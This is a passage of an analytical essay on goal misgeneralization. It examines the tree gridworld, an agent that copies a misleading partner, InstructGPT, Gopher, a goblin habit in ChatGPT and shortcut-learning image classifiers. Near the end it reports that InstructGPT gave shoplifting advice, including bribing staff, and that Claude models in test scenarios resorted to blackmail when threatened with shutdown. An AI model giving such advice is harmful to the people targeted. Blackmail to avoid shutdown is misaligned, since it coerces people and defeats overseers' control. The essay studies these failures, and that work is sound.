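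That took a long time because a cleared grid provides almost nothing to learn from. A bare grid takes a million steps on average to grow its next tree. Even if all 256 grids were bare, a tree would appear in one of them only about once every 3,900 steps, and an agent that chopped it straight away would be back where it started. In some other runs, the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the agent cleared its forests and never recovered. The objective was as good as before, but with no trees left, the agent couldn't learn that clearing them had been a mistake.

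The tree agent's failure is unusual because the agent itself created the situations that its early training lacked. The mouse that learned to go to the corner could have practised forever without finding out that cheese can be elsewhere, because its training levels never changed. While the tree agent was clumsy, the grids stayed full and chopping faster was always better. As it became more skilled, it thinned the forests, and only then did fast chopping and sustainable chopping require different actions. Nobody had chosen a misleading set of training levels, although Shah and colleagues did design the game to produce the problem.

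### Whether an unfinished learner has a wrong goal

A sceptic can say that the tree agent was only halfway through its training, and that the researchers picked out its worst moment and called its behaviour then a goal. Every agent that learns by trial and error performs badly at first. A half-trained CoinRun agent falls into pits, but this doesn't show that falling is its goal.

Shah and colleagues answer this by treating the agent's experience so far as training and whatever it meets next as the test. They argue that, just before the collapse, its experience fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. When trees became scarce, it acted on a goal close to the second. This is a reasonable way to describe a system that never stops learning, because such a system has no final version to judge instead. This description also distinguishes the tree agent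 from the one in the pit, since clearing 10 by 10 grids of trees takes skill and falling into pits does not.

It is less clear that the agent already had the capability that their definition requires. They list its capability as chopping trees at a given speed, which suggests that it only had to slow down. Their definition allows only a little tuning, though, and the tree agent took a long time to change. But it spent most of that time without trees, so the delay is poor evidence of how hard the change was to learn. To test this directly, one could copy the agent at its peak, place the copies in grids with two or three trees, keep resetting those grids, and count the steps the copies take before they start to spare the trees. If the copies needed only a small fraction of the original training, the agent already had the capability.

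Even then, the case would be a poor example of a wrong *goal*. Before the collapse, the agent had mostly been in full or nearly full grids, where a felled tree is replaced within a few steps. It could not have learned there that growth nearly stops when the last tree goes. With the same experience, an agent that aimed for as many trees as possible in the long run would have made the same mistake. The CoinRun agent could not have been missing a fact of this sort, since its coin was often in plain view. The tree agent's behaviour looks at least as much like harmful ignorance as like a wrong goal. People who build learning systems have long worried about such ignorance, which they study as safe exploration, because a system may have to do harm once to find out that an action is harmful.

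The tree game is therefore weaker evidence that correct rewards can produce wrong goals than its dramatic curve suggests. Its reward was correct, its discount was almost certainly high enough, and the behaviour still scored close to zero. But the correct reward did eventually produce the correct behaviour. The zero-growth version is more worrying in practice, because the agent can't recover from its first mistake.

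Others have had little opportunity to check these results. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a course project write-up, reports that the original researchers confirmed they had released no code for the game. Its author rebuilt the game from the published description, replacing the original yes-or-no grids with drawn images, and trained an agent with PPO for about 100,000 steps. This showed that the program ran but was not enough to reproduce the collapse. The author estimated that a full attempt would take 30 hours on a rented GPU and cost about £45.

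## Cultural transmission: an agent that follows a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues designed both gridworlds to produce a failure, but for this example they used an agent that another DeepMind team had already trained for its own purposes. The agent learned to solve a puzzle by copying a partner who knew the answer, and it kept copying when the partner was wrong. DeepMind (2022) describes this as behaviour "that we didn't design", and the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* adds that producing it took no special effort. Like CoinRun, the case therefore bears on whether such failures happen by accident.

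### Spheres in a hidden order

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) describe the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. They use "cultural transmission" to mean passing knowledge from one individual to another. They wanted an agent that learns a skill by watching someone else and keeps it after that person has left.

They trained it in GoalCycle3D, a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and four or more coloured spheres. For each game, a program draws a hidden cyclic order in which the agent should visit the spheres. The rewards are:

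- +1 for the first sphere the agent enters in an episode, whichever it is;
- +1 for each sphere that comes next in the order;
- −1 for a wrong sphere, after which the agent continues as if this sphere were its first;
- 0 for re-entering the sphere it has just left.

Both directions round the cycle count as correct. With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, so a random order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five. The agent can't see the correct order in the world, so it has to experiment or watch a partner who knows it.

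A possible loophole in this formula is that an agent can also earn points by repeating part of the cycle, because it loses a point only when it jumps back to the start. The team checked this with a scripted bot in a five-sphere game. The full cycle scored highest, averaging 23.5 points, compared with 12.6 for loops of four spheres, 8.3 for loops of three and 1.2 for loops of two. The formula also never rewards the agent for being near its partner.

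### How the agent learned to copy

The team called its best agent MEDAL-ADR, after the ingredients of its training. They used a standard actor-critic algorithm and added the following:

- Memory (M): the network contains an LSTM, so it can remember where it has been and what happened there.
- An expert (E): a scripted bot that knows the order walks round the spheres in the same world.
- Dropout (D): the bot disappears from the agent's view at random moments and later returns. An episode lasts 1,800 steps and contained between 2 and 40 of these switches on average, depending on the setting.
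- An attention loss (AL): an extra training target makes the network predict where the bot is.
- Automatic domain randomisation (ADR): a program widens the range of training worlds as the agent improves, by changing their size, terrain and obstacles, as well as the bot's speed and how often it disappears.

The trained agent follows the bot, remembers the route and continues on it after the bot has gone. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct cycle it walked went in the same direction as the bot's, although the opposite direction would have earned the same reward.

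### The anti-expert test

Shah and colleagues tested this agent in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and turned off the dropout so that the partner stayed visible. They paired it with the usual expert bot, a random bot, or an "anti-expert" bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, and ran each pairing on 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far below a policy that acts at random.

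The score is so low because an anti-expert can get every step wrong. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, for example, it can go round in the order A, C, E, B, D, where no step follows the correct order forwards or backwards.

| Behaviour over ten spheres | Spheres entered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert | A B C D E A B C D E | +10 |
| Follows the anti-expert | A C E B D A C E B D | −8 |
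| Follows the anti-expert until the first −1, then experiments | A C E A D C B A E D | +4 |
| Picks one of the other four spheres at random each time | varies | −0.6 on average |
| Enters one sphere and stops | A | +1 |

The third row is an unlucky case. An agent that remembered every result and reasoned from it would find the order after at most three wrong spheres. The random policy that Shah and colleagues used for comparison is closer to the last row, since an agent that presses its controls at random seldom reaches a sphere. They say it usually scores 0 or 1.

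The test worlds were 32 metres wide, larger than the 20 to 26 metre worlds in which the original team had trained the agent it analysed. The pairing with the expert controls for this difference. Shah and colleagues also produced an ordinary breakdown by flipping the agent's view upside down, which left it stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, the agent still found its way past obstacles and reached one sphere after another.

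The behaviour clearly passes the high-or-low test, because under the formula used in training, the agent gains a point for the first sphere and loses one for every sphere after that. Discounting doesn't change this, since a series of −1s is worse than standing still at any discount factor above zero. Searching for the correct order would have been better than standing still. If each sphere takes 75 steps to reach, then with the team's discount factor of 0.99387, a careful search after the first −1 is worth about 0.8 points on average, while following the anti-expert is worth about −1.7.

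### Does the attention loss reward following?

The attention loss is the most obvious candidate for a hidden fault in the training objective. An auxiliary loss can misspecify a task even if the reward formula is correct, because training optimises both. Here the designers added a target that concerns only the partner, and the agent then relied too much on the partner.

At each step, the network uses the contents of its memory to predict the partner's position relative to the agent. The attention loss is the distance between the predicted and true positions, or zero when the partner is hidden. It is multiplied by 10 and added to the reinforcement learning loss. The true position comes from a sensor whose output the network never receives, so the agent doesn't need the sensor after training.

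None of this rewards the agent for following its partner, since the agent can predict exactly where the partner is and still walk the other way. Even if a nearby partner is easier to locate, the prediction loss doesn't train the agent to stay close, because the program computes that loss on recorded play, in which the agent's movements are already fixed. Changing the network's weights can improve the predictions for those recordings, but it can't move the agent closer to its partner in them.

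The attention loss still had a large effect on what the agent learned. The team removed one ingredient at a time and trained ten networks for each version. Without the attention loss, the agents scored zero because they ignored the expert bot and learned nothing from it. Agents without a memory and agents without an expert also scored zero. A higher weight on the attention loss made agents pay more attention to the expert, so the team set the weight to 10.

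The agents trained without the attention loss failed at the task altogether. The loss was therefore needed for learning anything useful here, but this comparison can't show whether it favoured the wrong goal over the intended one.

A different run provides better evidence. When the team trained an agent with the attention loss but without the automatic widening of the worlds, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order without the bot. The attention loss, which was present throughout, did not prevent the agent from becoming independent. It probably makes one feature of the scene easier to learn from, like the extra input grids that marked the dish in the game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

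One could measure this influence directly by training several agents with different weights on the loss, all high enough for the agents to learn the task, and pairing each with an anti-expert. If agents trained with lower weights stopped following the anti-expert sooner, the loss would be part of the reason that agents follow a misleading partner.

### A curriculum that kept copying worthwhile

The widening of the worlds deserves more suspicion than the attention loss. The program that chose the training worlds did not go by the agent's reward. It used a separate measure of how much the agent's score depended on the expert:

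CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo is its score when the agent is alone throughout. The program made the worlds more varied when this measure rose above 0.85 and less varied when it fell below 0.75.

The next table applies the measure to several imaginary agents. The last row uses the scores from the anti-expert example.

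| Agent | Partner's score | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order by itself | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows, but forgets when the expert leaves | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an anti-expert and remembers its route | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 1 |

In the table, an agent that solves every puzzle by itself gets the lowest score, and one that copies an anti-expert gets the maximum. The team never gave an agent the maximum score for copying an anti-expert, because they defined the measure only for partners who know the order. But the last row shows that the measure rates copying regardless of the result.

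The measure also influenced what the agent became. In the run without widening, the game had four spheres on a small, flat field. Once the agent could find the order by itself, CT fell back towards zero while the agent's score kept rising, and it became more efficient than the bot. This phase never came when the team let the program enlarge the worlds, as they intended. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that the training worlds had to be hard enough for learning from the expert to remain better than independence. The team justifies this as expedient, since their project was about transmission and they left experimentation for later. They also required an average CT of at least 0.80 when they chose a version of the trained network to analyse.

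The same reward formula produced an independent agent in one set of worlds and a dependent one in another, which is good evidence that the formula itself was sound. It is also a strong argument for counting the training environment as part of the specification. CoinRun's designers never thought about moving the coin, whereas here the designers saw an agent stop depending on its partner and then arranged the training worlds to prevent this.

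In a research post, DeepMind (2020) itself used "task specification" in this wide sense, to cover the choice of training environment and auxiliary rewards as well as the design of the reward. By that standard, the agent's specification was flawed. Shah and colleagues use a narrower sense when they say that there was no reward misspecification, and in that sense they are right.

The curriculum may not fully explain the failure, though. An agent that can find the order by itself might still follow a partner whenever one is present, since it would lose little or no reward by doing so in training. The team reports no test of its independent agent with a misleading partner. Such a test would show whether independence is enough to keep an agent from following misleading partners, or whether the agent also needs some experience with them.

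### What the designers wanted

Shah and colleagues give the intended goal as "navigate to rewarding points" and the goal the agent learned as "imitate demonstration". But the agent's designers wanted it to imitate. They defined a measure of imitation, tested how faithful it was and presented the perfect match in direction as a success. A sceptic could say that the agent learned what its designers intended, and that another team later called this a mistake.

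The two versions of the paper support both imitation and reward as the agent's intended goal. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues added imitation to the title of the journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), but they also write there that the "overall objective" in GoalCycle3D is to visit the spheres in the correct order and earn reward. The 2022 version describes the best policy as finding a correct order "by experimentation or observation of an expert", which treats watching the expert as one of two ways to reach the same end.

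Both versions also list copying wrong routes among the agent's limitations and call it objective misgeneralisation, an earlier name for goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues thank Edward Hughes, who was on the original team, for alerting them to the example. So the people who built the agent did not want it to follow a partner along a route that repeatedly gave it a reward of −1.

The team wrote the reward formula before anyone built an anti-expert, and the formula already took away a point for every wrong sphere, no matter who had led the agent there. In the line-or-gem maze, by contrast, nobody had decided before the test which object should count. The cultural transmission case therefore passes the check on intention. The designers wanted imitation because it is a quick way to find the right spheres, and they did not want it when it led to the wrong ones.

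It is less certain exactly what the agent learned to imitate. It may remember a path over the ground or the order of the spheres. The team suggests a simple test in which the spheres are moved when the expert disappears but their order stays the same. Either way, "follow the partner" is too narrow a description, since the agent keeps walking the wrong route its partner showed it even after the partner has gone.

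### Could it have found the right order?

To do what Shah and colleagues wanted, the agent would have had to notice the first reward of −1, stop following the anti-expert and work out the order by trial and error. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition only if the agent was capable of this.

The agent could detect the −1 reward. Shah and colleagues say that it receives its past reward as an input, and the appendix of the 2022 paper confirms that the network receives the previous step's reward along with what the agent sees.

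It is much more doubtful that the agent could find the order. In an episode without a bot that the team plotted, the agent fails to solve the task. The CT measure suggests that this was typical. If the agent never outscored the expert, the formula for CT implies that its solo score was at most (1 − CT) times the expert's. The average CT was at least 0.80, so the agent alone would have earned no more than about a fifth of what the expert did. The expert bot was slightly inefficient, so the agent may have outscored it in some worlds, which would loosen this bound a little.

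Experimentation is hard to learn in this game because careless experiments lose points. In the example with five spheres, an agent that picks its next sphere at random loses about 0.2 points per sphere in the long run. Networks that the team trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres, which is safe but never reveals the order.

Shah and colleagues' definition also counts an ability that a little tuning would bring out. There is some reason to think tuning would work, since the agent on the small field learned to experiment after it had learned to copy, while networks trained without an expert did not. But that field was flat and had only four spheres, and a random order there is right a third of the time, compared with a twelfth in the anti-expert test. No one appears to have measured how much extra training MEDAL-ADR would need. Until someone does, the agent's failure to find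 the right order is best treated as at least partly a capability failure.

This doesn't excuse the agent's other mistake of continuing. It could have stood still without knowing the order, and that would have avoided most of its losses. If it had stopped after two or three penalties, it would have looked helpless, and nobody would have cited it as an example of a wrong goal.

In one episode in the 2022 paper, a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the agent's mistake. The agent followed the bot along the correct route for 900 steps, and kept following it when it switched to a wrong one. In a companion episode, the bot also showed the correct route for the first half but then disappeared, and the agent continued on the correct route alone. This suggests that by the time of the switch in the first episode, the agent should have known a correct order and been able to walk it without the bot.

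This is stronger evidence of a misplaced goal than the anti-expert test that Shah and colleagues made famous, because the agent did not have to discover anything. But there is much less of it, since the plot shows a single episode and the journal version leaves it out. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a few hundred pairs of identical episodes in which the bot either becomes misleading or disappears at the same moment. Comparing the agent's scores in the second half would show how much it loses by following a partner against what it had already learned.

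The team's analysis of the network is consistent with this. They found one unit in its memory that becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakens this activity when the agent is alone, but not when the bot is present. The network thus seems to register penalties but disregard them when the bot is there. This is only a hint, because it comes from a single unit in a few plotted episodes, and nobody altered the unit to see whether the agent's behaviour would change.

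The agent could still be interpreted as having the right goal and a false belief that partners always know the way. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe such training as building in approximately the best possible inference from experience. An ideal reasoner who had only met partners with the right order would have no reason to consider that one might be wrong. A similar argument applies to the tree agent, which could not have known that the forest would stop growing. But the tree agent had not yet seen the damage, while this agent received a −1 at every sphere and could compare the partner's route with its own results. If it had such a belief, no evidence in the episode could change it, which makes the belief hard to distinguish in practice from a goal of copying.

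### Partners the agent never met

The agent never trained with a partner that led it the wrong way. The team writes that the agent met only near-perfect experts, and that its failure is therefore unsurprising. Elsewhere, the 2022 paper says that the training worlds made the expert less reliable over time. This refers to the bot's speed and how often it disappears. A slow or absent expert is less useful, but it still never shows a wrong order.

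After training, the team also tested the agent with random noise added to the expert bot's movements. The agent could still work out and remember the route with up to 30 percent noise, and with 50 percent it still succeeded while the bot was there. It can therefore cope with noisy movements, but it has no defence against a partner that steadily follows the wrong order, and no training episode gave it a reason to develop one.

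This gap is the same kind as the one left by CoinRun's fixed coin. Whenever the partner was in view, following it and visiting the right spheres required the same behaviour. The team chose perfect experts as partners for a practical reason, since an agent can learn the value of copying only from partners worth copying. The team was not trying to produce a failure, so Shah and colleagues class the example as found "in the wild".

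To fix this, the team proposes training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect the agent to learn what they call selective social learning, judging which partners to learn from and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues endorse the idea as an example of more diverse training. The team first proposed it in 2022 and repeated it in the November 2023 journal version without reporting a test.

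The proposal would leave the reward formula unchanged, like the repairs to CoinRun that moved only the coin. The ten-sphere example suggests roughly how many bad partners the proposal might need. We can compare an agent that follows every partner with a selective one that follows until the first −1 and then experiments, assuming the unlucky case of +4 whenever the partner is an anti-expert.

| Share of anti-experts | Follows everyone | Selective agent |
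|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1% | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| 10% | 8.20 | 9.40 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.00 |

With misleading partners at 1 percent, following everyone lowers the score by only about 0.12 points out of ten, so training could easily produce an agent that does this. At 10 percent the loss is large enough to discourage it, but following selectively takes a skill that MEDAL-ADR seems to have lacked, so a mixed group of partners might at first just teach the agent to avoid spheres after a penalty. Training would probably have to begin with reliable experts and continue until the agent can experiment by itself before adding misleading partners. The program that picks the worlds would also need a new measure, because an agent that had learned to doubt its partners and find its own way would score close to zero on CT, and the present program would respond by making its worlds easier.

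## Two language-model cases: InstructGPT and arithmetic questions

In the games, anyone can use the reward formula to work out the reward a given behaviour would have received. That is much harder for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its answers. Shah and colleagues list it only as a "possible example" because they could not find out what those judgements had been. Their other language-model case involves no reward. In it, a model that has just read ten correct worked examples asks a pointless question about arithmetic.

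### A reward learned from rankings

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers, and trained the model in three steps.

1. Labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
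2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers labelers would prefer.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

An episode is one prompt and one answer, with no discount, so a short horizon can't explain the model's behaviour. Besides the reward, the training objective included a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point and an extra target that kept it good at predicting internet text. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the extra target may encourage bad behaviour that is common in such text.

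The reward function is the reward model, a network with six billion parameters, and nobody can check it by reading it.

### The shoplifting answer

One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same kind. InstructGPT gave practical advice, including bribing an employee. The researchers had picked the prompt to show this behaviour, but the answer was a random sample.

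According to Shah and colleagues, InstructGPT's designers wanted a helpful, truthful and harmless model but got one that is informative even when this does harm. They give two possible explanations. Training may have included so few harmful questions that "answer informatively" and "answer informatively unless the question is harmful" earned nearly the same reward, which would make this goal misgeneralization. Alternatively, the labelers, whom OpenAI had told to put helpfulness first, may have been inclined to prefer the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was misspecified.

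One InstructGPT author's guess, shared privately with Shah and colleagues, was that the labels were noisy, with some labelers probably preferring harmful answers and others not. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is still unclear.

### What the labelers had to prefer

The InstructGPT paper includes an excerpt from the labeling instructions. Under these instructions, being harmless and truthful matters more than being helpful for most tasks, and a harmless answer does not promote illegal activity. Someone who read only this excerpt would think that training had penalized the shoplifting answer.

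But those instructions were for the final evaluation. When producing the training data, labelers had to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. They also say that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about", so they knew that their training signal differed from what they wanted. They write that they allow the model to produce harmful answers on request, and they attribute the shoplifting answer to the priority on helpfulness.

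This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that the reward was misspecified, since some labelers may have marked down advice on theft whatever the instructions said. On ordinary prompts, two labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time.

The paper also gives some evidence that harmful questions were rare. Labelers marked as sensitive 0.9 percent of the prompts with example answers (about 115) and 6.9 percent of the prompts for the reward model (about 2,300). "Sensitive" is much broader than "harmful", since the team used it for anything that might upset people, including political content. The reward model's prompts could therefore have included anywhere from a handful to a couple of thousand requests for help with wrongdoing.

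Both explanations could be true, but rarity alone would not make the reward correct. If labelers followed the rule about helpfulness, training on more questions about theft would only have taught the model to answer them more reliably. In Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), a write-up of his talk, Ouyang expects that making the model more harmless will probably take more human feedback. That feedback would work only if labelers ranked refusals above answers.

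Ouyang and colleagues use both kinds of explanation for two smaller faults. InstructGPT hedged at length when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. They suspect the labels caused this, because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain things. InstructGPT also accepted the premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. They suspect this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. They didn't test either suspicion, but the two cases show that one training run can plausibly produce both kinds of failure.

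### What noisy labels would do

Training on noisy rewards pushes the model neither way only if the labelers split almost exactly evenly.

The researchers trained the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Suppose it learned this perfectly, and that a share p of labelers prefer a certain piece of harmful advice to a certain refusal. Leaving aside the extra target for predicting text, the best policy under the training objective multiplies the original odds of giving the advice rather than the refusal by

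(p / (1 − p))⁵⁰.

The exponent is 1 divided by 0.02, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Labelers who prefer the advice | Factor by which the odds of giving it change |
|---|---|
| 40% | divided by about 640 million |
| 49% | divided by 7.4 |
| 50% | unchanged |
| 51% | multiplied by 7.4 |
| 60% | multiplied by about 640 million |

Real training would not get close to these numbers, because it stops before the optimum and because a reward model that predicted its own labelers' choices only about 72 percent of the time can't reliably detect a one-point majority. Still, the pressure can be strong even when many labelers disagree, so the guess about noise doesn't help much unless we know which way the majority leaned.

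### Records that would settle the case

The most useful records are the rankings for harmful prompts where some answers gave advice and others refused. If every answer gave advice, labelers had no refusal to prefer. This may well have happened often, because most of the ranked answers came from models trained on the example answers, very few of which dealt with sensitive prompts.

The labeling form also had a box for "gives harmful advice". A labeler who ticked it and still ranked the answer first was probably following the rule about helpfulness. Measuring the noise in the rankings would require pooling similar prompts, since most comparisons had only one labeler.

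The other record needed is the reward model's score for the shoplifting answer, along with its score for a polite refusal. The high-or-low test for InstructGPT compares these two scores. Together with the rankings, they would distinguish between four possibilities.

| Labelers' rankings on harmful prompts | Reward model's scores | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Advice above refusal | Advice higher | The labels rewarded the behaviour |
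| Refusal above advice | Advice higher | The labels were right, but the reward model generalized badly from them |
| Refusal above advice | Refusal higher | The reward was right, and the language model misgeneralized or had too little practice |
| No such comparison | Refusal higher | The reward happened to be right where the labels left the matter open |

In the second row, the labelers would have done nothing wrong, but the language model would still have trained on a faulty reward. This could not happen in the games, because their reward formulas were not learned.

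OpenAI does not seem to have published the rankings or the scores. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists a model card, sample outputs and two sets of labeling instructions in the InstructGPT repository, one set for the final evaluation and one for rating toxic text. Until the rankings or the scores are published, InstructGPT shouldn't count as an example of correct rewards producing a wrong goal. What the team wrote about its own instructions suggests that the rewards were not correct.

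### "What's 6?"

For the arithmetic case, Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten short dialogues. In each one, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for each value in turn, then gives the answer. Gopher had to continue the prompt with a new expression that had zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to ask a question or give an answer at each turn.

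With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the values it needed and then answered, but it also asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

All ten examples were correct, and every expression in them had at least one unknown variable. In that respect they resemble CoinRun's levels, where the coin was always at the end. But the prompt also opened by describing the computer as handling expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and asking for the values of unknown ones, so it covered 6 + 2. If that description counts as part of the specification, the prompt specified the intended behaviour, and Gopher failed to use information it had been given.

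Weak instruction-following therefore explains much of this behavior, because Gopher had learned to predict text, not to obey instructions. In a document where the computer has opened with a question all ten times, another question is a likely continuation, regardless of the instructions in the first paragraph. That question isn't obviously an error under Gopher's training objective, which was to predict what comes next in human writing. The high-or-low test can't be applied here, because no part of Gopher's training scored these dialogues for good arithmetic or for unnecessary questions.

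Gopher did more than copy the format of its examples, though. Every example contained two questions, yet it asked one question when the expression had one unknown and three when it had three. Its only fixed habit was to open with a question. Whether to call that habit a goal is partly a matter of taste. Shah and colleagues' broad definition of a goal allows it, but asking one question is a very small task.

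Some cheap variations would show more about what Gopher was doing:

- The user could reply "7" to "What's 6?". If Gopher then answered 9, it would be treating the 6 as an unknown, which looks more like confusion than a wish to ask questions. In the published samples the user always repeats the number, so they can't show this.
- All ten examples could begin with the computer saying "Let me see". If Gopher copied the phrase just as faithfully, the question would look like a habit of format.
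- The examples could be left out and only the description kept, to see how well Gopher follows the rule by itself.

Including one example without unknowns might well fix the problem, but that result would be consistent with all three readings. The most likely reading is that the model copied a habit from the examples, which a model better at following instructions would have overridden. The case shows that correct examples can teach an unwanted behaviour without any reinforcement learning, but it provides no evidence about correct rewards.

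### Goblins in ChatGPT

Two investigations from 2026 come closer to supplying what is missing for InstructGPT, because the companies that trained the models looked for the cause in their own training.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless oddity in the company's models, which mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

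OpenAI then examined the rewards used to train this personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to otherwise similar answers without them. That reward was misspecified, because it favoured the unwanted behaviour. Nobody has published such a comparison for the shoplifting answer.

The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. The model may have generalized badly, using a rewarded style where nobody had asked for it. Later training could also have reinforced the habit, because OpenAI points out that it can reuse a model's own answers as examples or preference data, and the training signal then contains goblins too. OpenAI both removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so we can't tell from the fix how much each explanation contributed.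 GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

### Blackmail by Claude

The other investigation reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models in fictional scenarios that threatened their continued operation, and the models often resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* gives a rate of up to 96 percent in some scenarios.

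Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations. Faulty rewards in the later stages of training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Or the model might have picked it up in pretraining, when it learned to predict text, and later training failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, without situations in which the model uses tools and acts by itself.

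This gap looks like the one in CoinRun, since rewards can be correct in every conversation without covering how a model should act when it controls an email account. But the behaviour has a different origin. CoinRun's agent learned to run right because its training rewarded it for doing so. On Anthropic's account, Claude had already learned the tendency to blackmail from text, and reward training failed to remove it. The case therefore shows that correct rewards can fail to remove a bad tendency, which is a weaker claim than that they can produce one.

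The fix fits this account. The Next Web (2026) describes new training data in which fictional AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain their reasons. It also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic ran most of its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their pretraining ended before Anthropic published the original blackmail results, so they could not have learned about the test from that publication.

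But good examples might also have corrected behavior that came from a faulty reward, so their success doesn't rule out that explanation. A more direct check would be to use the reward signal that trained Claude 4 to score both the blackmail transcripts and transcripts in which the model accepts being shut down. If blackmail scored higher, Anthropic would have to reconsider the faulty-reward explanation it set aside.

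## Image classifiers that learn shortcuts from labelled data

In supervised learning, an image classifier is given pictures with labels such as "landbird" or "pneumonia", and training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. This kind of training has no actions, rewards or episodes, so the check does not need to cover the discount or the time limit. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, grass is a shortcut to "cow".

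*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the often-cited cow example as a thought experiment, in which a network trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Unlike this one, the examples below are all supported by data.

Each case requires checking whether the labels are true and comparing how well the shortcut and the real feature predict them. Labels look easier to check than rewards because each one is either true or false. But even if every label is true, when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real feature does, a network that relies on the shortcut is doing what it was trained to do.

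### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from a third system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive X-ray above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

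The network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its scores within each hospital suggest that the drop was not due to a loss of skill when it was tested in Indiana.

| X-rays tested | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
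| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within either training hospital, although the Indiana figure is rough because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there were positive. It lost only an advantage that exists when the two hospitals' data are pooled. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 percent at NIH. More than nine in ten positives came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five negatives came from NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

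Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital. This shows that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

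The evidence that it did comes from an experiment with five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
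| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
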